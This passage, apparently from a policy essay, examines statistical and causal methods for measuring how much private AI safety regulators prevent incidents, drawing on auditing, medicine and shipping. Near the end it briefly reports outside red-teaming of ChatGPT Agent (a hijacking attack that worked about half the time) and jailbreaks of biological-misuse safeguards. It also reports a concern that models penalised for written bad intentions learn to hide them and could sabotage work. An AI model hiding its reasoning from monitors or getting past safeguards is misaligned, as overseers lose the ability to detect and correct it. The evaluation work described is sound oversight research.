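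Movers can also reveal differences in measurement. Doctors record more illnesses in regions where patients receive more care, so the same patient can look sicker in the records after moving there. Finkelstein and colleagues used movers to estimate how much of the recorded illness was due to the region. A developer's reported incidents might likewise rise from 12 to 15 because regulator B searches the developer's logs more thoroughly than regulator A did. The authority therefore needs an independent count of incidents from before and after the move.

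The results describe developers that change regulator, which may differ from other developers. Those that leave regulator A may be the ones it suited least, in which case their experience would make A look worse than it is for the clients that stay.

### Leaving a strict regulator as trouble builds

The model assumes that when developers change regulator is unrelated to other changes in their incident rates. Economists call this assumption exogenous mobility, and it may often fail in a market where developers choose their own regulators.

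Suppose the developer in the example has just lost its best safety engineers. It expects A to notice and demand expensive changes, so it moves to B. If its rate would have risen to 14 even under A, B is responsible for only 1 of the 3 additional incidents. But if A would have made the developer hire replacements and kept the rate at 12, B is responsible for all 3, even though the data on rates look the same in both cases.

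Companies do something similar when they shop for an auditor's opinion. An auditor that doubts a company can stay in business must say so in a "going concern" opinion, which can alarm lenders and investors. *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion* found that distressed American companies successfully avoided this warning by switching auditor or by keeping one they expected to be more lenient than the alternatives. Among companies that switched to avoid the warning, auditors more often gave no warning before a company failed, and the companies more often had to correct their accounts later. This pattern did not appear among companies that shopped by keeping their auditor.

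*Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* found that after companies switched auditors, they more often changed their accounting estimates in ways that raised reported profit. The companies that did so were also more likely to correct their accounts later.

Regulator shopping can bias the estimate for a lenient regulator in either direction. If troubled developers move from regulator A to the more lenient regulator B, the model attributes to B incidents that would have happened anyway. But if B overlooks many of those incidents, its clients' reported incident rates may fall, making B look better than A.

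Some clients leave because their overseer is inaccurate. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches (2019)* studied American companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm. Those that avoided a going-concern warning by switching tended to be at low risk of bankruptcy, and they chose offices that gave few false alarms. Their later accounts were better than those of companies that tried and failed to avoid a warning. An authority therefore shouldn't assume that every developer leaving a strict regulator is hiding a problem.

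### Checking what happens around a move

As in any difference-in-differences comparison, one check is whether the developer's rate was already rising faster than other clients' rates before it left A. Finkelstein and colleagues found a small rise in patients' use of care before moves to high-use regions, but their results held when they used only the years close to the move. A sudden illness that prompted a move would leave no such trend, but it would probably cause a burst of treatment that then faded, and they saw no sign of one.

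This check is less reassuring when applied to AI developers, because managers often know about resignations or a risky launch well before the incident rate changes. Board minutes and the departing client's correspondence with A might show more than another year of incident data.

A second check compares moves in opposite directions. If moving from A to B adds 3 incidents per million agent-hours, moving from B to A should remove 3. Suppose it removes only 1. Moving itself may be disruptive, since any new regulator has to learn the client's systems. If m is the effect of moving and d is the difference between B and A, then

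m + d = 3 and m − d = −1,

so m is 1 and d is 2. Finkelstein and colleagues allowed for a general effect of moving in this way. With moves in only one direction, the analyst could not have separated the two effects and would have overstated the difference between the regulators by half.

The estimate can be wrong even when the changes are symmetric. Suppose A and B are equally good, but developers join B when their safety is about to get worse and join A when it is about to improve, perhaps because A's approval impresses customers. Rates could then rise by 3 after every move to B and fall by 3 after every move to A. Huang and colleagues also point out that comparing opposite moves between two groups of firms doesn't test the longer chains on which most estimates depend.

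The old regulator's influence may also outlast the contract. If A made the developer install good monitoring, that monitoring would still help under B, and the rate might stay at 12 for a year before rising to 15. An analyst who looked only at that first year would find no difference between A and B. Bonhomme and colleagues cite evidence from Sweden that past employers continue to affect workers' pay, which the standard model rules out. Following developers for several years after a move would show whether their rates drift, although by then other things will have changed too.

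### When Arthur Andersen's clients had to move

We learn more from moves that clients did not choose. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American audit firms, collapsed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at its client Enron. It had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, and all of them needed a new auditor, whether or not they had been happy with the old one.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. On eight measures from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud or misreporting than other large companies. After the scandal, new auditors, journalists and investors examined the former clients much more closely. The study counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have affected whether they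 happened. If both groups had committed fraud equally often and the scrutiny exposed every case among the former clients, then

share of fraud normally detected = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at Andersen's former clients.

The best estimate was 33 percent, with a margin of error from 24 to 45 percent. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true share is lower.

These results show how forced moves can mislead people who use them to judge regulators. About three times as much old fraud came to light among Andersen's former clients as among comparable companies, so an analyst who dated each fraud by its discovery would have concluded that the new auditors had roughly tripled fraud.

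Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, also found that errors in the accounts of Andersen's former clients were discovered faster than errors at similar companies that kept their auditor. The new auditors' fresh look probably helped, but the suspicion surrounding Andersen makes it hard to say how much.

The evidence is mixed on whether the accounts themselves improved. Blouin, Grein and Rountree's *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (2007) found no clear improvement in unexplained accruals, the measure of audit quality described earlier. But according to Dyck and colleagues, Nagy's *Mandatory Audit Firm Turnover, Financial Reporting Quality, and Client Bargaining Power* found lower unexplained accruals among the smaller former clients. Smaller companies may have had less power to resist a new auditor's demands.

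Andersen's clients had to change audit firms, but they could still choose whether to follow their old team. Blouin and colleagues found that companies were more likely to follow the team to its new firm if switching was costly, and more likely to go elsewhere if their owners had more reason to distrust managers. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of the clients kept the same audit partner. For those companies, a comparison of the old and new audit firms is partly a comparison of the same people's work before and after the move.

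### Using a regulator's exit

If a private AI regulator lost its licence, all its clients would have to move. Suppose A's four clients all go to B for this reason. Their average rate rises from 12 to 14, while the rate among B's existing clients rises from 13 to 14. B's effect is then 2 − 1 = 1 higher than A's. Because no client moved on account of its own private troubles, this estimate is more credible than one based on a single developer that chose to leave.

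If the authority revokes A's licence after an unusually bad year, regression to the mean will make any successor look good. The test is fairer if A closes because its owner retires or its funding runs out. Sudden exits are also better than announced ones, because clients have no time to change their behaviour in advance.

When A has several possible successors, the authority could divide A's clients among them at random. If it lets the clients choose, the analyst should keep all of A's former clients in one group when estimating the effect of leaving A. The authority should also record which of A's staff move with the clients.

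Finally, the authority should have the successors search the logs from A's last year and date every incident by when it happened. If they find 30 incidents and A had reported only 10 of them, A detected or disclosed at most a third. The authority should count all 30 in A's record, even though the successors found most of them.

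## Few developers and rare incidents

Even a good comparison group can't show what a regulator achieved if there are too few incidents or developers. In the invented lottery among twelve developers, regulator A's clients averaged one fewer incident per million agent-hours than B's, but luck could easily have produced that gap. Collecting more data, the usual remedy, helps much less than one might expect in AI because it mostly means more incidents at the same few companies.

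### How many incidents a comparison needs

If incidents happen independently of each other and at a steady rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals the expected count. A developer that averages 100 incidents a year will usually have between 80 and 120, even if its safety doesn't change.

Suppose two groups log the same number of agent-hours, and A's clients truly have 25 percent fewer incidents than the comparison group. The analyst takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts. Its standard error is about

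√(1/N + 1/M),

where N is the expected number of incidents in the comparison group and M, the number among clients, is 0.75 × N. The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.2877. The analyst wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when there is no effect, and has 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect when it is real. For that, the effect must be 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard errors away from zero. Since 1/N + 1/(0.75 × N) is 2.333/N, this gives

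N = 2.333 × (2.802 ÷ 0.2877)² ≈ 221.

The comparison group therefore needs about 221 incidents, and the clients will have about 166. Smaller effects need far more:

| True reduction | Incidents in the comparison group | Incidents among clients |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 25 |
| 25% | 221 | 166 |
| 10% | 1,493 | 1,343 |

At 16 incidents per million agent-hours, the comparison group would reach 221 incidents in about 14 million agent-hours. For a serious kind of incident that happens once in ten million agent-hours, the group would need over two billion agent-hours to reach the same count. A difference-in-differences estimate needs nearly twice as many incidents in each group and period because it combines four noisy counts instead of two.

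### Thousands of incidents at two companies

Each incident counts in these figures as a separate piece of evidence about the regulator, but incidents at one company share causes, a problem statisticians call clustering. For example, a single faulty update can produce a thousand wrong payments.

Suppose A and B have one client each, and each client has 5,000 incidents. Chance variation in the counts gives the ratio of the two companies' rates an error of only about 2 percent. But suppose companies' rates also typically vary by 30 percent for reasons unrelated to their regulators. This variation alone gives the ratio an error of about 42 percent, and another 50,000 incidents would not reduce it. The authority would learn almost nothing about how the regulators differ, even though it had measured the difference between the companies very precisely.

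With k developers in each group and m incidents at each developer, the variance of the estimate is roughly

(2/k) × (s² + 1/m),

where s is the typical difference between companies, here 0.3. More incidents shrink only the 1/m. Even if that term were zero, detecting a 25 percent reduction with 80 percent power would take at least 18 developers in each group. With four in each group, as in the running example, the authority could reliably detect only reductions of about 45 percent or more. Difference-in-differences helps if companies' changes vary less than their levels do, but s never falls to zero.

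Medical researchers face the same limit when they randomise whole clinics or teams. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) give a quick check in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*. The number of clusters in each group must exceed the number of people per group that a trial randomising individuals would need, multiplied by the correlation between people in the same cluster. Their example is a trial of support workers meant to raise breastfeeding rates from 40 to 50 percent, with 20 midwifery teams in each group. A trial randomising individuals would need 385 women per group. If the correlation is 0.005, the product is about 2, and 22 women per team are enough. If the correlation is 0.07, the product is about 27, which is more than the 20 teams available, so no number of women per team would be enough.

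Detecting an effect on rare events takes a lot of data. *Evaluation of a novel device for the management of high blood pressure* describes a pregnancy-care trial designed to detect a 25 percent fall in an outcome that affected 1 percent of women. With at least nine centres adopting the device in random order, the trial would need 6,300 such outcomes for 99 percent power. A simple Poisson calculation for the same fall and power gives about 900 outcomes.

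An analyst who ignores how few developers a regulator covers will often find effects that don't exist. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated a treatment that did nothing, with 100 untreated units for comparison. A standard test that should have given a false alarm 5 percent of the time gave one 84 percent of the time with one treated unit, 35 percent with two and 15 percent with five. With a single treated unit, the regression fits that unit exactly, which leaves no variation around the fit and makes the reported error far too small. The comparison units can't correct this unless the analyst assumes that treated units vary as much as untreated ones, which is doubtful if a regulator attracts unusual clients.

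### Counting the possible draws

When a lottery assigned the developers, the analyst can avoid such assumptions by counting the possible draws, as with the six coin tosses in the twelve-developer example. Statisticians call this randomisation inference. The p-value is the share of possible draws that give a gap at least as large as the observed one, and researchers conventionally look for a p-value below 0.05.

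Suppose eight developers enter a draw that gives four to A and four to B, with these results:

| | Incidents per million agent-hours | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Developers drawn for A | 8, 10, 11, 13 | 10.5 |
| Developers drawn for B | 12, 15, 16, 17 | 15 |

There are 70 ways to choose A's four developers from the eight. If the regulators are equally good, each developer would have had the same rate in any draw, so the analyst can calculate the gap between A and B for all 70. Besides the actual draw, only one favours A at least as strongly, the one that gives A the rates 8, 10, 11 and 12. Swapping the two groups in each of these draws gives two more that favour B by as much. The p-value is 4/70, or 0.057, which misses the conventional threshold of 0.05 even though A's clients had 30 percent fewer incidents.

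The smallest p-value this design can produce is 2/70, or about 0.03, when every one of A's clients does better than every one of B's. Six developers split three and three allow only 20 draws, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10. This limit would hold even if each developer had a million incidents and A had prevented nearly all of its clients'.

Pairing similar developers reduces the error in the estimate, but it also reduces the number of possible random assignments. Eight developers can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, but only 16 if they are in four pairs, which makes the smallest possible two-sided p-value 0.125. The authority could decide that a threshold of 0.05 is too strict, depending on the consequences of a wrong licence decision. If developers chose their own regulators, the 70 splits were not equally likely, and the p-value is not justified.

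### Five or six frontier developers

The companies building the most advanced models are few enough that these limits matter most. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers five "largest frontier AI developers": OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. These five and Nvidia signed the White House accord. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that all six have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December.

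The FRONTIER Act would probably cover about as many developers. A cosponsor quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office described its targets as "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's size thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so officials could not include smaller developers to get a larger sample.

Hadfield and Clark concede that if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, it will be hard to sustain competition among regulators, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing business. With six developers, three regulators could have two clients each. Comparing any two of those regulators would then involve four developers, and there are only six ways to divide four developers equally between two regulators, so the p-value could never fall below a third. Hadfield and Clark suggest that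 governments could limit each regulator's market share to protect competition, but this would also leave less evidence about each regulator. They hope a global market would support more regulators, but it would add to the evidence only if it brought in more developers, since a company such as OpenAI is the same developer in every country.

A regulator's contribution should be easier to isolate among companies that build products on top of these models, such as payment agents or medical note-takers, because each regulator could easily have 18 of them. But many would depend on the same few underlying models, so an analyst would have to check that one regulator's clients did not mostly share a supplier.

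### Shrinking estimates towards the average

An authority with noisy estimates can still make better guesses by pulling each one towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. The weight an estimate deserves is

weight = variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of the estimate's error).

If regulators' true effects on incident rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the estimate for A has a standard error of 20 points, the estimate gets a weight of 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2. If A's clients appear to have 30 percent fewer incidents than they would under the average regulator, the best guess for the true reduction is 6 percent. The best guess is so much smaller because an ordinary regulator with a lucky year is much more common than one that is truly 30 percent better.

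The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so there is roughly a three-in-four chance that A is better than average.

The result depends heavily on how much regulators differ. If the true spread is 20 points, the best guess is 15 percent, and if it is 5 points, less than 2 percent. With only three or four regulators, the authority can hardly tell from the data which case applies. Shrinkage also assumes that, before seeing the results, the authority has no reason to expect one regulator to be better than another. If A has twice the staff, it may be wrong to pull its estimate towards the same average.

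### Rankings of schools, health boards and surgeons

Public bodies have often published rankings without allowing for this uncertainty. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) examined several in *League Tables and Their Limitations*. One analysis covered the final exam results of 21,654 students at 325 British schools and colleges, adjusted for their earlier results. For about two thirds of all pairs of schools, the data were not enough to tell which was better. The adjustment changed schools' results a lot, with a correlation of only 0.59 between raw and adjusted results.

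Rankings in health care were no more reliable. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter compared teenage conception rates in 15 Scottish health boards and could confidently place only seven in the top or bottom half. They also analysed 17 of the heart surgeons whom New York State had ranked by their patients' death rates. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, these rates ran from 1.0 to 5.5 percent, but they were based on only 211 deaths in 7,595 operations. They could confidently place five surgeons in the top or bottom half, and only two after shrinkage.

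Critics of the New York figures pointed out that 46 percent of surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other within a year, and concluded that the adjustment for illness was faulty. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought such movement was inevitable when people of similar ability are ranked. They recommended using rankings only to pick out institutions at the extremes for further study. A licensing authority could use rankings of private regulators in the same way, but the further study would have to use something other than incident rates.

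### Pooling years

The simplest way to get more incidents is to combine several years of data. This assumes that the regulator's effect stays about the same and that each year provides independent evidence. The second assumption often fails, because a company with unusually careful managers this year will probably have them next year too. If half of the variance between companies is permanent, five years of data reduce the typical difference from 30 percent to about 23 percent, compared with 13 percent if the years were independent.

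The incident rate will probably change over time. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* expects serious AI incidents to become more frequent as models improve. A comparison group can account for that trend, but only if the analyst compares the groups within each year before combining the years. Suppose every developer has 10 incidents per million agent-hours in the first year and 30 in the second. If A's clients log 1 million hours and then 3 million, their pooled rate is 25. If the comparison group logs 2 million hours each year, its pooled rate is 20. The pooled rates suggest that A made its clients less safe, although both groups had the same rate in each year.

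Pooling results over several years also means relying on old data. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter calculated that three years of pooled exam results would describe students three to five years ahead of those now choosing a school. In that time, an AI developer may have replaced every model in the data, and its regulator may have replaced its own methods.

### Counting models or deployments

There are many more models than developers, and far more deployments (separate installations at customers). Treating each model or deployment as a unit of analysis assumes that its incidents are largely independent of those at the same developer's other models or deployments.

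Under Hemming and colleagues' formula, a group of m related units carries as much information as m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between them. If six developers have ten models each, the 60 models carry as much information as about 11 independent ones when r is 0.5, and fewer than seven when r is 0.9. The correlation between models from one company may well be closer to 0.9.

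Deployments are more useful when the regulator's requirements differ between them, as they would if the authority randomised within a company. If all deployments have the same regulator and the same model, even a thousand deployments mainly improve the measurement of one developer.

### Counting lesser events

Near misses and minor failures are much more common than serious harm, so an authority could count them. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident would cover some of these events. Unlike California's law, it would include unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt.

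Using lesser events to measure a regulator's effect assumes that it also reduces serious events, in a known proportion. That is plausible when both have the same cause. If agents sometimes ignore spending limits, a fix that prevents small overpayments should prevent large ones too. But a regulator could halve the number of wrong invoices by making agents ask for confirmation, and do nothing to stop a thief from copying the model. An authority can test the assumption for moderately serious harms once enough of them have occurred, perhaps across the whole industry. Counting lesser events also doesn't solve the shortage of developers.

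### Stating a prior

In a Bayesian analysis, the authority states its belief about a regulator's effect before seeing the data, called the prior, and then uses the data to update it. The shrinkage calculation is an example, with a prior centred on the average regulator. The method always gives an answer, even with two developers, but with little data the answer mostly reflects the prior.

Suppose two officials see the estimate that A's clients have 30 percent fewer incidents, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. Beforehand, one expected no difference and the other expected a 20 percent reduction, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The first now expects a 6 percent reduction and the second expects 22 percent. They started 20 points apart and are still 16 points apart. If the standard error had been 5 points, they would have ended at 24 and 28 percent, only 4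 points apart.

Evidence from other industries, such as the modest effect of random workplace inspections on injuries, could inform the prior. Using that example assumes AI oversight resembles workplace inspection, which people can reasonably dispute. Stating the prior at least lets them see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a good regulator halves it. By the earlier calculation, detecting that reduction would take 49 catastrophes in the comparison group, or 4,900 developer-years. With three developers, that would take more than 1,600 years, and any government would change the rules before a second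 catastrophe.

Pooling years or counting models separately cannot help when there have been no catastrophes to count. Lesser incidents provide plenty of data, but nobody can check how they relate to catastrophes until some catastrophes have occurred. The most dangerous failures may also have causes that never produce lesser incidents, such as a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do something drastic.

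The absence of catastrophes is weak evidence, but a Bayesian analysis can use it. Suppose an authority thinks regulator A is equally likely to be good, with each client having a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a year, or poor, with each client having a 2 percent chance. A then oversees four clients for five years without a catastrophe. The chance of such a record is 82 percent if A is good and 67 percent if A is poor, so the authority should raise its probability that A is good from 50 to 55 percent.

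## Tracing individual findings to prevented failures

An authority can learn little from incident rates when a regulator has four clients and no catastrophes have occurred, but it can still examine individual findings. Suppose the regulator discovers that a client's payment agent will send money to a stranger if an invoice contains hidden instructions, and the client fixes the agent. The regulator deserves credit for preventing thefts if the client would not have found the flaw itself, the fix works, and thieves would otherwise have exploited the flaw. Emails, test logs and old copies of the software can provide evidence on all three points.

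### Contribution analysis

The evaluation specialist John Mayne developed contribution analysis for programmes that nobody can test with an experiment. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, argues that evaluators can still get reasonable evidence by checking each step through which a programme is supposed to work, and by paying attention to whatever else could have produced the result. For the invoice flaw, the method's six steps would look like this:

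1. **State the question.** An evaluator can investigate whether A's finding prevented thefts from this client's customers in 2028. Whether A "improves safety" is too vague.
2. **Write down the causal chain and what could break it.** A finds the flaw, the client fixes it, and the thefts do not happen. The chain breaks if the client already knew, if the repair fails, or if no thief would have tried.
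3. **Gather the existing evidence for each link.** This includes A's dated report, the client's change to its code, and a repeat of the attack on the repaired agent.
4. **Assemble the account and look for rival explanations.** Perhaps a supplier's update closed the same hole that week.
5. **Collect more evidence where the account is weak.** The evaluator could attack a copy of the agent that has the supplier's update but not the client's repair. If the attack fails, the update would have been enough.
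6. **Revise the account.** If it is still weak, the evaluator returns to the causal chain or looks for further rival explanations.

BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, part of an online guide to evaluation methods, stresses that an outcome usually has a combination of causes, called a causal package. The method can therefore show that the regulator's finding was a necessary part of the package, but it can't measure what percentage of the credit the regulator deserves.

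The link from repair to prevented thefts is usually the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe a theft that did not happen. The client's logs may help. Suppose they show that attackers tried the hidden-instruction trick 20 times in the year after the repair, and the trick works half the time on an old copy of the agent. That suggests 10 prevented thefts, but without the repair the client would probably have noticed the first few thefts and fixed the flaw itself, making the true number lower.

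An evaluator can combine the links in a rough calculation:

expected thefts prevented = chance the client would have missed the flaw × chance the repair works × expected thefts if the flaw had remained.

With invented values of 0.8, 0.9 and 5, the answer is 3.6. This result is only as reliable as those guesses, but anyone who disagrees with it can see which guess to challenge.

### How much a piece of evidence proves

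Process tracing, a method from political science and history, helps an evaluator decide how much each piece of evidence should count. TASO's *Process tracing*, a briefing from a British centre for research on higher education, describes it as the search for "diagnostic" evidence that supports or overturns rival explanations of a single case. For regulator A, the strength of a piece of evidence is

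P(evidence if A made the difference) ÷ P(evidence if A made no difference).

Here, "A made the difference" means that the client would not have found the flaw within a year on its own. Researchers commonly distinguish four tests:

| Test | Probability of the evidence if A made the difference | Probability if A made no difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Fairly high | Slightly lower | The client publicly thanks A |
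| Hoop test | Almost 1 | Moderate | The client's earlier records do not mention the flaw |
| Smoking gun | Low | Almost 0 | An earlier email cancels the client's only test for hidden instructions |
| Doubly decisive | Almost 1 | Almost 0 | Client staff who don't know about the flaw search an old copy for a year and miss it |

If the client's records show that it already knew about the flaw, A fails the hoop test, which rules out its claim. Passing proves much less, because the client might have found the flaw on its own the following week. An email about the cancelled test would be a smoking gun that nearly settled the matter in A's favour, but the absence of such an email would mean little.

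The evaluator can update the odds that A made the difference by multiplying them by how many times more likely each new piece of evidence was if A made the difference than if it did not. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1. The client's log does not mention the flaw. That omission was certain if A made the difference and 50 percent likely otherwise, a ratio of 2. The client's test plan contained no test for hidden instructions, which was 80 percent likely if A made the difference and 20 percent likely otherwise, a ratio of 4. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives 8 to 1, or a probability of 89 percent.

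That estimate is too high because it counts the same fact twice. A client with no test for hidden instructions would almost certainly have nothing about them in its log, whether or not it would have found the flaw later. Once the evaluator knows about the test plan, the log provides no further evidence, and the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent.

### Two separate searches

A more direct way to learn what a developer would have found is to let it look. The developer and regulator A search the same version of a system over the same period without sharing their findings. Each deposits a dated log with a third party, which opens both logs when the search ends. Suppose the developer finds 60 flaws, A finds 40, and 24 appear in both logs:

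| | A found it | A missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer found it | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Developer missed it | 16 | 24 (estimated) | 40 (estimated) |
| Total | 40 | 60 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

A found 40 flaws, 16 of which the developer did not find. If A claimed credit for all 40, it would overstate its contribution by a factor of 2.5.

The estimated figures come from capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. A found 24 of the developer's 60 flaws, or 40 percent. If A is equally good at finding flaws that the developer missed, its 40 findings are also 40 percent of the total, so the total is

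60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100.

Together the two sides found 76 of an estimated 100, which leaves about 24 unseen. Chance alone gives that estimate a margin of error of about 20 either way.

A bigger problem is that the two searches are rarely independent in the statistical sense, even when nobody shares findings. Some flaws are easy for everyone to find. The same 60, 40 and 24 could come from a system with 120 flaws:

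| | Number of flaws | Developer finds | A finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 40 | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| Hard flaws | 80 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| All flaws | 120 | 60 | 40 | 24 |

In this case, 44 flaws remain unseen instead of the estimated 24, because the easy flaws inflate the overlap. The estimate can also be too high. If A deliberately searches where the developer is weak, the overlap might be only 12, and the formula would give 200 flaws in total. With AI systems, underestimates seem more likely, since developers and regulators may well use similar tests and overlook the same kinds of flaw.

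The 16 additional findings are a direct count, so they don't depend on this assumption. But the developer might have found some of them a few weeks later. To check, staff who haven't seen A's log could keep searching an old copy of the system. If they find a flaw after three months, A's contribution for that flaw is three months of earlier protection. A third party also needs to judge how serious each flaw is and whether two log entries describe the same one, ideally without knowing who wrote them. The third party should pass on dangerous flaws immediately, since the log already records who found them.

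The design misses safety work that a developer does because it expects an inspection. Suppose the developer hired extra testers when it heard A was coming, and would otherwise have found only 45 of the 76 known flaws. A's contribution is then 31 flaws, not 16. A regulator would score zero if the prospect of its inspections led developers to find every flaw first. A developer might also search less carefully because it relies on A, in which case A's contribution is less than 16.

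An authority could choose half of a developer's products at random, announce that A will search them, and compare how hard the developer searches each half. This comparison would still miss any extra effort that the prospect of oversight prompts across the whole company.

### How port inspectors attribute defects

Shipping has a rule for deciding when a failure is a private overseer's responsibility. Many countries let private classification societies survey the ships on their registers and issue safety certificates on their behalf. Port inspectors then check visiting ships and detain those with serious defects. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), an agreement among the maritime authorities of Canada and many European countries, sets out when inspectors should attribute such a defect to the society.

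Under the Paris MoU's *Criteria for Responsibility Assessment of Recognised Organisations (ROs)*, the society must have carried out the last survey for the certificate that covers the defect. If the country of registration did that survey, the society is not responsible, even if it originally issued the certificate. The inspector then considers the kind of defect and when it arose:

| Defect | Is the society responsible? |
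|---|---|
| Serious structural defect, such as corrosion or cracking | Yes, unless it clearly arose after the last survey |
| Serious defect in equipment or fittings | Yes, if the last survey was less than 90 days ago or the defect clearly existed then |
| Out-of-date equipment | Yes, if it was already out of date at the last survey |
| Failure in the ship's safety management | Only with clear evidence that it existed at an audit within the last 90 days |
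| Accidental damage, or equipment that was probably stolen | No |

This checklist is a simple form of process tracing. Corrosion usually develops slowly, so a surveyor probably had the chance to see it, whereas a pump may have broken only recently. The 90-day limit is arbitrary, but it lets an inspector decide when there is no better evidence. An AI authority would probably do better to ask whether the regulator had assessed the version of the model that failed, since a developer can replace a model the day after an assessment.

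The Paris MoU uses these decisions to rate the societies. It counts detentions with at least one attributed defect over three years and compares the count with two limits:

0.02 × N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.02 × 0.98)),

where N is the number of inspections. A society below the lower limit generally gets a high rating, one above the upper limit gets a low rating, and the rest are medium. In the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Bureau Veritas had 31 such detentions in 12,261 inspections. Its limits were 219 and 271, so its rating was high. The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 11 in 273 inspections, just above its upper limit of 10, and got a low rating.

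The ratings count towards each ship's risk profile, according to the shipping magazine Hansa, and port authorities use these profiles to target inspections. A society's clients can therefore lose time and money if its rating is poor.

But the ratings barely distinguish among good societies, because the formula allows for a detention rate of 2 percent when the average in 2025 was 0.43 percent. They can also make small societies look better than they are. Intermaritime Certification Services was rated high after 78 inspections with no attributed detentions, but a society with a true detention rate of exactly 2 percent would have about a one-in-five chance of the same record.

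The rule also measures blame rather than contribution, since a society gets no credit when its surveyors make owners repair defects. The FRONTIER Act would likewise give an IVO no credit for failures it prevented.

The Paris MoU is now replacing the case-by-case judgement. According to its *Information on new RO performance calculation*, inspectors began linking each serious defect to a certificate in January 2026. From 6 July 2027, ratings will count the defect against whichever society issued or endorsed that certificate. A society will be rated high if its detention rate is below average and low if it is at least twice the average, with separate criteria for societies that have few inspections.

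The Paris MoU presents the change as a way to match its ratings of countries' ship registers. The change should also remove one source of inconsistency. Kühl (2026), writing for marine insurers in *Ensuring consistency in PSCO qualification schemes*, writes that inspectors with uneven qualifications may treat similar situations differently from port to port. But a society may now have to answer for defects that arose after its survey, and accepting old, badly run ships will make it look worse. An AI authority would face the same choice between judgements that vary from one official to another and a mechanical count that is more prone to selection effects.

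### What outsiders found at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have published several cases in which outside evaluators found a problem and the company changed something. None of these evaluators was a licensed private regulator, but the cases show what evidence a licensing authority might have.

In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new vulnerabilities CAISI found. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computers the agent could reach during the session, and to impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI first thought that other protections made the flaws harmless. It then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and the full attack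 worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

This is good evidence that CAISI found a real flaw and that OpenAI fixed it. CAISI was testing the released product, so OpenAI's checks before launch had apparently not removed the flaw, which passes a hoop test. However, OpenAI might have found the flaw soon afterwards, and the account contains no evidence that any criminal was close to finding it.

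AISI, the UK institute, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of the classifiers that detect dangerous content. After testing again, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. By then, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

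The repeated tests make this case stronger evidence than CAISI's that the repairs worked, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI needed AISI to find the flaws, because OpenAI's wider programme included more than 5,000 hours of other testing. Without a comparison of the findings, nobody can tell how many flaws only AISI found. AISI could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and test without account bans, which OpenAI had switched off. Real attackers lack these advantages and might never have found some of the flaws.

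The best evidence that an outsider noticed something the developer had missed comes from Anthropic. METR reviewed drafts of the company's 2025 report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One concerned the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them, which would make monitoring its reasoning less useful.

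Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic (2025) said that internal miscommunications had become clear "only in response to questions from METR", and that this work "helped accelerate some changes in our practices".

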